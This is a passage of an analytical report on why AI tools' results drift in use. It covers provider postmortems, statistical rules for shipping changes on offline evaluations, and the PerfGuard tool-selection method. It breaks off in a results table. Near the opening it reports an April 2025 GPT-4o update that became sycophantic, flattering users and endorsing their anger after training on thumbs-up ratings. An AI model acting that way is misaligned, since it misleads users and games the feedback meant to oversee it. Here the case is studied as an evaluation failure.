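Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the offline tests generally looked good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday could see that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. On Monday it began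 restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI thinks one cause was training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, so a model made too agreeable by this training would tend to score well in them. Online evaluation can miss a decline in quality when it relies on users' immediate reactions.

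### Faults and settings around an unchanged model

A model can also perform worse without any change to the model itself. The table lists six changes that Anthropic identified after users complained. Anthropic described the 2025 cases in *A postmortem of three recent issues* and the 2026 cases in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| What went wrong | Claude models | Dates |
|---|---|---|
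| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, 2025 |
| Unsuitable words became likely | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2, 2025 |
| The likeliest word sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, possibly others | Late August to September 4, 2025 |
| Default reasoning effort was too low | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 4 to April 7, 2026 |
| Earlier reasoning disappeared every turn | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 26 to April 10, 2026 |
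| Instructions limited length too strictly | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | April 16 to April 20, 2026 |

Anthropic reported the share of requests affected only for the routing fault, which sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change then increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

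These shares of misrouted requests help explain why tests missed the fault. Suppose a tool normally succeeds 80% of the time, and every misrouted request fails. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower its success rate by 0.64 percentage points, less than the standard error of about 1.8 points on a 500-task benchmark. Misrouting 16% would lower it by 12.8 points, enough to reverse most leads at the top of a leaderboard.

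The fault also affected some users much more than others. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud service the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. The same model could therefore perform differently depending on where a customer bought access.

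The other two faults of 2025 affected how Claude chose its next word. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other was in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips. A workaround had hidden it until Anthropic fixed a rounding problem and removed the workaround. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

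Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, spot checks and small trial releases. It says these missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy tests. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic then planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, where a routing fault would show up.

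The 2026 problems were in Claude Code and related products and didn't affect the API, so a benchmark that called the models through the API would have shown no change. Anthropic's tests did show that the lower effort setting slightly reduced quality, but the company decided that much faster answers were worth the loss. It announced the change inside the product, and most users kept the new default. It reversed the decision after users said they preferred better answers.

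The disappearing reasoning came from an attempt to save money on sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude then lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps and repeated itself. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

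Under the length limits, Claude was to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing found no problem. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Some users reported much larger effects. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The average drop can be small even when some users see a severe one. The reasoning bug would have repeatedly affected people who often returned to long sessions, but might never have affected those who finished each job in one sitting.

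The longest of the six problems lasted about five weeks, so a benchmark rerun every quarter could have missed them all. Some faults are even shorter. Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that the head of OpenAI's Codex team admitted in May 2026 that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 perform worse in Codex for two days.

Developers can avoid some of these changes by requesting a dated version of a model, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", rather than a name that always points to the latest one, as *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) advises. This would have kept the 2023 updates out of a workflow until OpenAI withdrew the old version. It wouldn't have prevented the routing fault, where both sets of servers ran the same model, or the Claude Code problems, which came from the harness.

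### Outages, broken connections and prices

Providers' status pages record many short failures. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates on Codex* (2025) covers about four hours on November 7 and 8, and its *Elevated errors on model gpt-5.5 in codex* (2026) covers about 50 minutes on April 24. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that on November 27 the company deployed a fix for elevated errors on its newest model within minutes of posting that it was investigating.

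Even if every request failed during a four-hour outage, a tool with steady use would lose less than one percentage point from its monthly success rate, because four hours is about 0.6% of a month. But a job that has to run during those four hours may fail completely. It makes sense to switch to another tool during an outage, but not to rank the original tool lower once it has recovered.

A failed connection can be harder to interpret. OpenAI's status page lists a 34-minute incident in January 2026 under the title *Codex Github Issues*, which suggests a problem with the link between Codex and the site that stores users' code. Suppose the shop owner's agent can't save its pictures because its login to the shop's website has expired. Every image generator will seem to fail, which creates a level gap but no rank gap. If only the login to one generator has expired, that generator drops in the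 ranking even though its pictures are as good as before. An evaluator can distinguish these cases from bad pictures if the records include the type of error.

A price change can make a different tool the best choice even if no tool's success rate changes. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) separates "reward drift", where the quality of a model's answers changes, from "cost drift", where its price does. Its example of cost drift is OpenAI cutting GPT-4o's input price by roughly 50% in 2024. Suppose tool A succeeds 80% of the time at 10 cents per attempt, and tool B succeeds 70% of the time at 5 cents. For a user who can spot failures and try again, a correct result costs 12.5 cents on average from A and 7.1 cents from B. If A's price halves, its correct results cost 6.3 cents on average and it becomes the better buy.

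Prices can rise too. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected complaints from Reddit users that DeepSeek's API had become four times more expensive. These complaints are weak evidence about the actual price. But users can easily check a provider's price list, whereas detecting a change in quality takes many runs.

### Different and harder work

As tools improve, people may give them harder jobs. Suppose an agent completes 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, and a quarter of its tasks are long. Its success rate is 80%. A new version completes 95% of short tasks and 65% of long ones, so its users start giving it long tasks half the time. The success rate is still 80%, although the agent has improved at both. With the old mix of tasks, the rate would have been 87.5%. Anyone who compares the two versions needs to know what kind of task each run involved.

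There is good evidence that demand changes. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Codex, found that the share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The share had reached 25.6%, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), which notes that a model estimated the task lengths from a 0.1% sample of individual users.

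Part of this rise could come from people using Codex more often. If 1% of all requests are that large, someone who makes 2 requests has about a 2% chance of making one, and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. The share of requests that are large would be a better measure of whether the work is getting harder. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that all the data come from OpenAI and that the study doesn't measure whether output quality improved.

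*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and includes a measure of success. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic also had a model estimate what each job would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27%. The estimates for building, operating and fixing software each rose by about a third or more, so a shift towards more expensive kinds of work doesn't fully explain the increase.

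Success rates in sessions that produced code rose over the same period. If the more valuable tasks were also harder, that rise understates how much the tool improved. But value is only a rough guide to difficulty, and a model judged success from the transcripts, which don't show whether anyone later used the work.

The people using a tool can also change. In Anthropic's data, novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex was growing fastest outside its original audience of software developers. Some of these newcomers will be experts in their own fields. But if novices went from 10% to 40% of a tool's sessions, and succeeded 15% of the time while everyone else succeeded 30% of the time, overall success would fall from 28.5% to 24%. An evaluator could easily mistake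 this for a decline in the tool.

Changes in a tool and in its use can happen together, as OpenAI found when it investigated complaints about Codex in autumn 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected Codex to more outside tools, and Codex was replacing the conversation with a summary in a growing share of sessions, although session length had stayed fairly steady. In OpenAI's tests, performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose. OpenAI also tested earlier versions of the software and its instructions and found nothing that explained a steady decline.

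The investigation may have missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user called johnzfitch describes reporting it to OpenAI in January 2026 and tracing it to a security measure that first shipped on October 1, a month before the team published its findings.

### What the cases can establish

These reports show that a tool's results can change while its name stays the same, and several identify the cause precisely enough for the provider to fix it. Anthropic's account of the length limits is especially convincing because its engineers removed lines from the instructions and measured the effect. The usage studies are weaker evidence about causes because users, tasks and models all changed at once.

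These cases don't show how often such changes happen. Providers usually investigate after many users complain, and they choose which findings to publish. Faults that nobody notices go unreported, as do most updates that work as intended. Anthropic doesn't say how many changes it made in the same period, so its six problems could be many or few by comparison. A company that publishes detailed reports may also look less reliable than one that publishes none.

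These case reports also do not show how much rankings move on average. The provider reports each cover one company's tools, without measuring competitors on the same tasks over the same weeks. The 2023 study compared two models and found that their ranking on prime numbers reversed, but both came from OpenAI and the comparison covered only two dates. Estimating a typical change in rank would require running the same tasks on many tools at regular intervals, including weeks with no complaints.

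## Statistical theory: when a benchmark gain predicts a gain in use

OpenAI's offline tests of its April 2025 GPT-4o update generally looked good, but the release went badly. One release is too little evidence to judge how well such tests predict results in use. A team that has released many changes has better evidence, because it can compare each change's gain in the offline score with its gain in a live A/B test. If the two gains have usually moved together, the team may be able to release some future changes based on the offline score alone.

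Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, works out when a team can safely release a change based on evaluation scores alone. A change can be a new prompt, a new way of looking up information, or a different model, so replacing one AI tool with another counts. Each change has two true effects. The offline effect is the gain in score over all the tasks the test could draw on, and the online effect is the gain for users that a large enough A/B test would measure. The team needs offline effects to predict online effects across a set of comparable changes, a condition Schultzberg calls trial-level surrogacy.

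The idea comes from clinical trials, where researchers often want to use a quick measurement, such as a blood test, in place of survival. Patients with better readings may live longer even if drugs that improve the reading don't lengthen life. Researchers therefore compare many trials to see whether the drugs that improved the reading most also improved survival most. In Schultzberg's version, each product change takes the place of a trial.

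### Why agreement on answers or rankings is not enough

People usually validate an offline test by checking whether its LLM judge agrees with humans about individual answers, or whether the test ranks models in the same order as humans do. Neither check establishes trial-level surrogacy, which means that a gain on the test predicts a gain in use.

Suppose the judge that scores a support agent's answers matches human experts on every answer. A new version of the agent gets two more answers in every hundred right but writes twice as much, so some customers stop reading and ask for a person. The offline score rises and the online result falls, even though the judge scored every answer correctly.

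Agreement about rankings can come entirely from large differences between models. In Schultzberg's example of two groups of changes, both effects average −3 in one group and +3 in the other. Within each group, the two effects are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. The squared correlation (the share of variation in one effect that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for) is 0 in each group but 0.81 when the groups are combined. Similarly, a benchmark that reliably separates strong models from weak ones may be useless for deciding whether to keep a prompt edit. The reverse can also happen, as with the code review bots, whose offline F1 scores tracked changes in each bot but did not predict the bots' order in use.

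Schultzberg also rules out a stricter condition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, which requires the treatment in a trial to affect the outcome only through the quick measurement. Suppose every change affects users only by making answers more detailed. If users like the extra detail in half of the changes and dislike it in the other half, each change can meet Prentice's condition, but the size of the offline gain may not help predict whether users will benefit.

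### How noise hides the relationship

Schultzberg's main example is a customer support agent. In the offline evaluation, a judge checks whether each reply resolves the customer's problem correctly. The online outcome is the share of problems resolved without a human taking over or the customer coming back within seven days. The true effects of different changes have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points offline and 0.3 points online, and the squared correlation between the offline and online effects is 0.6.

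The team sees only estimates of these effects. The offline test has a limited number of tasks, which gives each estimate a standard error of 1 point. The A/B test has a limited number of users, which gives a standard error of 0.3 points. This noise spreads out both sets of estimates without making them move together any more closely. The variance of the offline estimates is 4 + 1 = 5, of which 80% is real. The variance of the online estimates is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, of which 50% is real. The squared correlation that the team observes is therefore about

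0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that saw 0.24 might give up on a fairly good offline test. Because the team knows the standard error of each estimate, it can correct for noise by subtracting the average squared standard errors from the observed variances, which brings them back to 4 and 0.09. The covariance, which measures how far the two effects move together, is about 0.465 and needs no correction if the errors in the two tests are unrelated. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the product of the corrected variances gives 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

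The correction works well on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. Schultzberg simulated logs of 200 changes with a true squared correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. The uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low on average. The corrected one was only 0.03 too high on average, but it typically missed by about 0.17 in either direction. Many teams also have far fewer than 200 changes. With 20, an observed correlation of 0.49 (a squared correlation of 0.24) would have a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.77, even before any correction.

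The correction can also make an offline test look better than it is. If a team scores offline the same conversations it measures in the A/B test, the errors in the two estimates may be correlated. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the average estimate from about 0.6 to 0.86.

Correcting for noise can overstate the correlation when teams screen changes before testing them live. Many teams run live tests only on changes that did well offline, as *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes at the bank Nubank. As with the GitHub Copilot candidates, this narrows the range of offline scores, which would normally weaken the correlation. But subtracting the full amount of noise from this narrower range can remove more variance than it contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the corrected estimate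 is 1 when the true correlation is 0.6. A different calculation fixes this, but only if the team knows its screening rule.

Correcting for noise isn't always worthwhile. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) removed noise from a log of past experiments to build a short-term measure to stand in for a slow, long-term one. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) studied how to choose the best stand-in from several candidates when its errors are correlated with those of the long-term measure because both come from the same customers. Removing the shared error made the ranking of candidates worse unless there were many past experiments. This doesn't undermine Schultzberg's correction, because the decision to release a change without a live test depends on how strongly the offline measure is related to the live result, as well as on which offline measure is best.

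### Deriving the ship, test or kill rule

In the support example, the average change raises the online outcome by 0.05 points. The standard deviation is 0.3, so about 43% of changes fail to improve the outcome or make it worse. The team wants to ship a change without a live test only if the chance of such a result is at most 5%.

Schultzberg assumes that both effects follow normal distributions. The expected online effect then rises in a straight line with the measured offline gain. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the offline estimates, 0.465 / 5 = 0.093. Since the average offline gain is 0.5 points, a change with a measured gain of *x* has an expected online effect of

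0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5).

True online effects vary around this line with a variance of 0.09 − 0.216/5 = 0.0468, or a standard deviation of 0.216 points. To keep the risk to 5%, the expected effect must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.356 points. Solving for *x* gives 0.5 + (0.356 − 0.05)/0.093, or about 3.8 points, which agrees with the 3.79 that Schultzberg reports. The same calculation in the other direction gives a limit of about −3.9 points, below which the team can drop a change with at most a 5% chance of losing a good one. The team runs live tests on changes that score between these two limits.

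| Measured offline gain | Expected online effect | Chance of no benefit or harm |
|---|---|---|
| −3.9 | −0.36 | 95% |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% |
| +1 | +0.10 | 33% |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% |
| +3 | +0.28 | 10% |
| +3.8 | +0.36 | 5% |

A gain of one or two points would be enough to change the order at the top of many leaderboards, but here it leaves a substantial risk even though the offline test is good. Under the rule, the team ships 7.1% of changes and drops 2.5% without a live test, so it still tests about 90% of them. With a 10% risk limit, the shipping threshold falls to 2.94 points, and the share of changes the team can decide without a live test rises to about 20%.

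The threshold depends heavily on the quality of the offline test. At a 5% limit, a squared correlation of 0.9 lowers it to 2.35 points, while one of 0.3 raises it to 6.28, which only one change in 200 would reach. Noise also raises the threshold. For a pass rate of about 60%, a standard error of 1 point requires roughly 4,800 tasks if the two versions' results are independent. With 500 tasks, the standard error would be about 3.1 points and the threshold about 12, which fewer than one change in 1,000 would reach. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces the noise, but a few hundred tasks are still unlikely to be enough for this decision.

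These thresholds assume that the team knows the true averages, variances and correlation. When Schultzberg estimated them from simulated logs of 200 changes, an average of 3.0% of shipped changes had no benefit or did harm. That is within the 5% limit, but the rate exceeded the limit in 13% of the logs. The rule also counts tiny and disastrous losses as the same error, so a team would need a separate safeguard against rare but serious harm.

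### When the judge is less accurate on one version

More tasks reduce random noise, but they don't correct for a judge that treats the two versions differently. Suppose the old version of the support agent gets 63% of answers right and the new one gets 65%. The judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones from either version. It passes 58.55% of the old version's answers and 60.25% of the new one's, so the measured gain is 1.7 points, 15% smaller than the true gain of 2 points. If every change's gain shrinks by the same proportion, the squared correlation stays the same and the team can adjust the threshold to match.

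Now suppose the new version's style is harder for the judge to follow, so the judge accepts only 87% of that version's right answers. The judge then passes 58.30% of all the new version's answers, and the 2-point gain is measured as a loss of 0.25 points. Adding tasks would only make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion that the new version is worse.

This could easily happen when a team swaps models, because LLM judges can favour outputs from their own model. To correct for it, the team can have people label samples from both versions and estimate the judge's accuracy on each. This can take a lot of labelling, since estimating the difference between 90% and 87% with a standard error of 1 point takes about 2,000 right answers from each version. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs between versions by at most 3 points, an observed loss of 0.25 points is consistent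 with a true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

### Outcomes that nobody measures

A team that uses the rule stops collecting some of the evidence that justified it. With a 10% risk limit, the team runs live tests only on changes with offline gains between −3.0 and +2.9 points. If larger gains stop helping users, which could happen if the team tunes to the offline benchmark, the team will have no live tests that show it.

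Schultzberg simulated such a case. Teams proposed 150 changes in each period, and from the seventh period onwards, true offline gains beyond 2 points came with steadily smaller online effects. Under the rule, teams shipped about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them had no benefit or did harm, about three times the stated limit. A statistical monitor of the remaining live tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

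The remedy is to run live tests, which Schultzberg calls audits, on a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship. The sample must be random because a team that audited only the changes it doubted would be misled about the rest. When the simulated team audited 40% of these changes, the monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it began. By then the team would have audited roughly 27 changes.

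An audit can run while most users already have the new version, so it needn't delay a release. At the 10% limit, the rule avoids live tests for about 20% of changes, but auditing 40% of the changes it ships would reduce this to about 14%.

### What headline tests can show

Schultzberg tried the method on data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. The analysis covers 183 headline changes, each from a separate randomised test. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline from 0 to 100 on how clearly it conveyed what readers would get, and the online outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

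The corrected squared correlation between the offline and online estimates was only 0.023. Noise was not the main problem, since about 93% of the variance in the offline estimates and 74% of that in the online estimates was real. At a 10% risk limit, a headline would have needed a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to skip the live test, so the rule required live tests for all 183 changes. Schultzberg also divided the changes into ten types, but each had only 9 to 27 examples, too few to establish whether the ratings worked for any type.

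This is good evidence that the rule can detect a useless offline score and fall back on live tests, but weak evidence about AI tools. The judge rated clarity, while a vague headline may get more clicks because it makes people curious, so there was little reason to expect a strong relationship between its ratings and clicks. Headlines may also be unusually hard to judge. *LOLA* (2024), which used the same archive, reports that survey participants did no better than chance at picking winners. A coding benchmark that tests whether programs work probably measures something closer to what users want.

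Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, got a better result from the same archive by asking GPT-4o-mini to predict the click rate itself. In 417 tests that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that was not, the question lowered the real click rate by an average of 0.116 percentage points. The model predicted a drop of 0.045 points, 39% of the real one. Adjusting the predictions with data on real clicks raised the estimated drop to between 0.07 and 0.08 points with the two more flexible methods. Matching the judge's question to the outcome therefore seems to help. But these figures are averages across tests, and a model can get an average roughly right while predicting individual changes poorly.

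Similar caution applies to web page tests. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had Gemini 3 Flash predict the winners of 330 real A/B tests from screenshots. Its agreement with the results was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the tests with statistically significant results, agreement was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. Judges that used different models or prompts agreed with each other at 0.74 to 0.88, but with the real outcomes at only about 0.2, so LLM judges that give the same verdict may share mistaken ideas about what users like. Counting only the confident predictions looked promising at first, but a check on new tests produced just 33 confident predictions, too few to show whether this approach works. The mostly negative result is more believable because Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells this kind of prediction.

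### Evidence from working products

Some product teams report much stronger relationships. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes changes to the recommendation system of the video company Kuaishou. Jiang and colleagues compared a language model's grades of written proposals with the results of live tests. The correlation was 0.67 for the overall grade, 0.74 for correctness, and between 0.49 and 0.61 for evidence, completeness and feasibility. For comparison, the Upworthy result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15.

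This evidence is at the right level because each proposal is a change with its own live result. But Jiang and colleagues don't report how many proposals the correlations cover or give margins of error. Proposals that improved the main outcome averaged 7.3 for correctness, and those that hurt it averaged 3.3, so the set may have included some obviously flawed ideas, which are easy to tell apart from good ones. Also, the model graded written plans, whereas a benchmark measures what a tool does on a set of tasks.

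Even if the correlations are accurate, they would justify few releases without a live test. Suppose the average proposal has no effect and both quantities follow normal distributions. With a 5% risk limit, only about the top 3% of proposals by overall grade, or the top 7% by correctness, could skip the live test. A correlation of 0.7 would still be very useful for deciding which proposals to test first.

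Nubank's customer support agents are closer to the AI tools in a workflow. Gupta and colleagues compared ten versions of an agent that handles questions about card deliveries with an older agent that could only look up information or transfer the customer. The versions that cut the failure rate in offline tests by 20 to 25 points had the largest gains in customer satisfaction, up to 37 points, while one that improved little offline had almost no gain. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but don't state its size. Many of the changes were large, such as letting the agent send a replacement card, and an offline test that detects a major new ability could still be a poor guide to small edits.

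Whether an offline gain predicts an online gain also depends on which online outcome is measured. A support team can raise satisfaction with its AI agent by passing difficult customers to humans, but the agent then solves fewer problems itself. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) found a similar conflict at the online shop OTTO, where higher scores on one offline measure of its recommendations predicted more clicks but a lower rate of purchases. The same offline gain could therefore be a reason to ship a change or to drop it, depending on which outcome the shop prioritizes.

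### Whether the next change resembles past ones

The rule assumes that the next change is a random draw from the same population as the past ones. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper and simulates what happens when a team mixes different kinds of change. The squared correlation was 0.72 in a group meant to resemble prompt edits, 0.02 in a group meant to resemble model swaps, and 0.27 in the combined log, a figure that describes neither group. When the team applied the combined rule to the model swaps with a 5% limit, 10.6% of those it shipped had no benefit or did harm. A rule based only on model swaps would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every swap to a live test.

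These figures are invented, so they aren't evidence that real model swaps are harder to predict. They show why someone choosing between AI tools can't rely on a log of mostly prompt edits. Defining the types of change in advance and analysing each separately would solve this, but few teams will have made 200 comparable swaps.

A team can't separate groups it doesn't know about. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker relationship between the two effects. The method estimated the overall squared correlation almost correctly, but 26% of the changes shipped using it had no benefit or did harm, when the limit was 10%.

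Repeated attempts can also break the assumption. If a developer keeps editing a prompt until its score passes 3.8 points, the final version is not a typical draw, because luck or tuning to the test may have raised its score. Even without that problem, stopping at the threshold means more releases score close to it, where the risk is highest. In the support example, 2.5% of all shipped changes fail to help, compared with 5% of those right at the threshold.

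Teams can partly test the assumption by fitting the relationship to older changes and checking its predictions on newer ones, but a relationship that passes may still fail for a new kind of change. In a simulation by Persson and colleagues, a new treatment affects people in a way that the model's predictions miss. The estimate for the new treatment was off by 0.14, against a true effect of 0.72. The simulation is weak evidence, because the estimate for the old treatments was also off by 0.12, against a true effect of only 0.30. But the argument holds without it, since past data can't reveal an effect that no past change had. Persson and colleagues recommend weighing the cost of a small live trial against the cost of a wrong release, and they find that the trial is worth more when the change is less like earlier ones. A newly released model with abilities that its predecessors lacked would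 be a strong candidate for such a trial, even if it led the benchmark by a wide margin.

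## Simulation experiments: correcting benchmark scores by comparing outputs

A small live trial can check a new tool before anyone relies on its benchmark score. An agent can also check tools while it works by giving the same step to several of them, comparing the results and adjusting the scores it uses to choose among them. PerfGuard, which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, does this for image tools. They tested it mostly on benchmark prompts, so the results are closer to simulated use than to field data.

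### How PerfGuard chooses a tool

In PerfGuard, GPT-4o interprets the request and judges the pictures, while smaller Qwen models plan the steps and choose the tools. To choose a tool, the model decides whether the step needs a generator or an editor, then assigns weights that add up to 1 across the seven dimensions on which that kind of tool is scored. For a red teapot to the left of two cups, it might give 0.3 to colour, 0.4 to position and 0.3 to number. PerfGuard then ranks the tools by the weighted sum of their scores, so the model never has to name one.

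The generators' starting scores come from *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark designed for prompts with several objects. Each category has 300 test prompts, and most models generated ten pictures per prompt. Automatic graders scored the pictures. To score colour for "a green bench and a red car", a vision model gives the probability of "yes" to a separate question about each object, and the two probabilities are multiplied. To score position, an object detector finds both objects and a program compares their centres. The table shows four of the seven scores for the generators in PerfGuard's library.

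| Generator | Colour | 2D position | Number | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 0.813 | 0.320 | 0.617 | 0.314 |
| FLUX | 0.741 | 0.286 | 0.619 | 0.313 |
| PixArt-α | 0.669 | 0.206 | 0.503 | 0.320 |
| SDXL | 0.588 | 0.213 | 0.499 | 0.312 |

SD3 also leads on shape, texture and depth. An agent using these raw scores would therefore pick SD3 for almost any request, and the weights would hardly matter.

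PerfGuard rescales the scores within each dimension before weighting them, which can change which tool it chooses, but Chen and colleagues don't give the formula. For example, if a prompt puts equal weight on colour and on interactions, such as one figure holding another, SD3 beats PixArt-α by 0.56 to 0.49 on raw scores. If the rescaling sets the best tool in each dimension to 1 and the worst to 0, PixArt-α wins by 0.68 to 0.63, because its lead of 0.006 on interactions now counts for more than SD3's lead of 0.144 on colour. That small lead is probably not real. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, grade interactions, PixArt-α came third of the four. Huang and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned version of PixArt-α, so its scores may not apply to the ordinary version that PerfGuard lists.

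Choosing tools by weights saves computing. Chen and colleagues simulated libraries of 10 to 200 tools and found that a model reading text descriptions used far more tokens as the library grew, while PerfGuard's token use hardly changed. The simulation measured only token use, not whether the choices were right.

### One comparison, step by step

To correct the scores, PerfGuard runs three tools on the same subtask: the two that rank highest and one picked at random from the rest. The random pick gives a tool with an unfairly low score a chance to raise it. This is a simple solution to the problem that bandit algorithms address. GPT-4o then ranks the three pictures from best to worst. It is instructed to prefer the most natural and coherent picture if several meet the request equally well.

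Each of a tool's scores then changes by

weight × step size × (expected rank − actual rank) / 3.

The step size is 0.13. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for colour and 0.3 for position, and PerfGuard predicts the ranking A, B, C, but GPT-4o ranks the tools B, C, A. Tool A ranks two places lower than predicted, so its colour score changes by 0.7 × 0.13 × (−2/3), or about −0.061. B and C each rank one place higher, so their colour scores rise by about 0.030. The table applies these changes to invented starting scores.

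| Tool | Colour before | Colour after | Position before | Position after | Weighted total before | Weighted total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.739 | 0.40 | 0.374 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.780 | 0.35 | 0.363 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.630 | 0.30 | 0.313 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

After one comparison, B ranks above A for this kind of task. PerfGuard then rescales the scores again.

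A run of difficult requests would lower every tool's success rate, but it doesn't lower every score, because all three tools get the same subtask. However, the three score changes always add up to zero, so the scores can't all fall when every tool does badly. This means the method can't measure a level gap, although it can correct a rank gap. If all the generators start drawing the wrong number of cups, for example, PerfGuard will keep ranking them without showing that none is good enough.

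Ranks also don't measure how much better one picture is than another. A picture that wins by a barely visible detail changes the scores as much as one that wins because the other two left out the teapot.

The weights determine how much each score changes, regardless of which requirement the output failed. If A drew the teapot in the right red but on the wrong side of the cups, its colour score would still fall by 0.061 and its position score by only 0.026. A would then be rated lower on requests that depend mostly on colour because of a mistake about position. Over many varied tasks, some of these errors should cancel out, because A would also lose on tasks with more weight on position, but they won't if the same two requirements usually appear together. Asking the judge for a separate ranking on each dimension would give more direct evidence but would make each judgement longer.

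### Many comparisons and new tools

PerfGuard's step size stays the same however many comparisons it has made. On the raw scale, SD3 starts 0.073 ahead of FLUX on colour, based on 3,000 pictures from each. If FLUX then beats SD3 once on a task where colour has all the weight, the gap shifts by 0.087 in FLUX's favour, which reverses the benchmark's ranking. If the scores are rescaled so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0, the reversal takes about four comparisons.

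With a fixed step, the ranking keeps changing even after the best tool reaches first place. Suppose A draws a better picture than B 80% of the time, and ignore the other tools and the rescaling. If A ranks first and wins, nothing changes, because its expected and actual ranks agree. If it ranks first and loses, its lead shrinks. Once that lead is smaller than a single correction, one loss puts B first and A's next win puts A back. A then loses first place after 20% of the comparisons it enters ranked first and regains it after 80% of those it enters ranked second, so it ranks first 80% of the time. An agent that always used the top-ranked tool would get the better picture 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if it always used A.

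Making the steps smaller as comparisons accumulate would reduce this problem. But a fixed step lets the scores adjust after a tool changes, which matters when providers update a model without renaming it. Chen and colleagues cite such updates as one reason for their method but report no experiment in which a tool changed partway through.

When a newly added tool has no benchmark scores, PerfGuard gives it the average score of similar tools on each dimension. A new generator would start with 0.703 for colour, behind SD3 and FLUX but ahead of the other two. With five generators in the library, it would have a one-in-three chance of being the random pick on a colour task. If it were picked and beat SD3 and FLUX on that task, its colour score would rise to 0.789 on the raw scale, SD3's would fall to no more than 0.770, and the new generator would move into first place.

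This is a reasonable way to avoid ignoring a new tool, but one lucky picture could promote a mediocre generator just as quickly. If newer models are usually better, the average will also tend to underrate a new one. Chen and colleagues don't report a test of this rule.

### How often PerfGuard chose the wrong tool

Chen and colleagues compared five ways of choosing a tool, using the benchmark's complex prompts, which combine several objects, attributes and relations.

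| Basis for the choice | Model choosing | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Text descriptions | Qwen3-14B | 77.8% |
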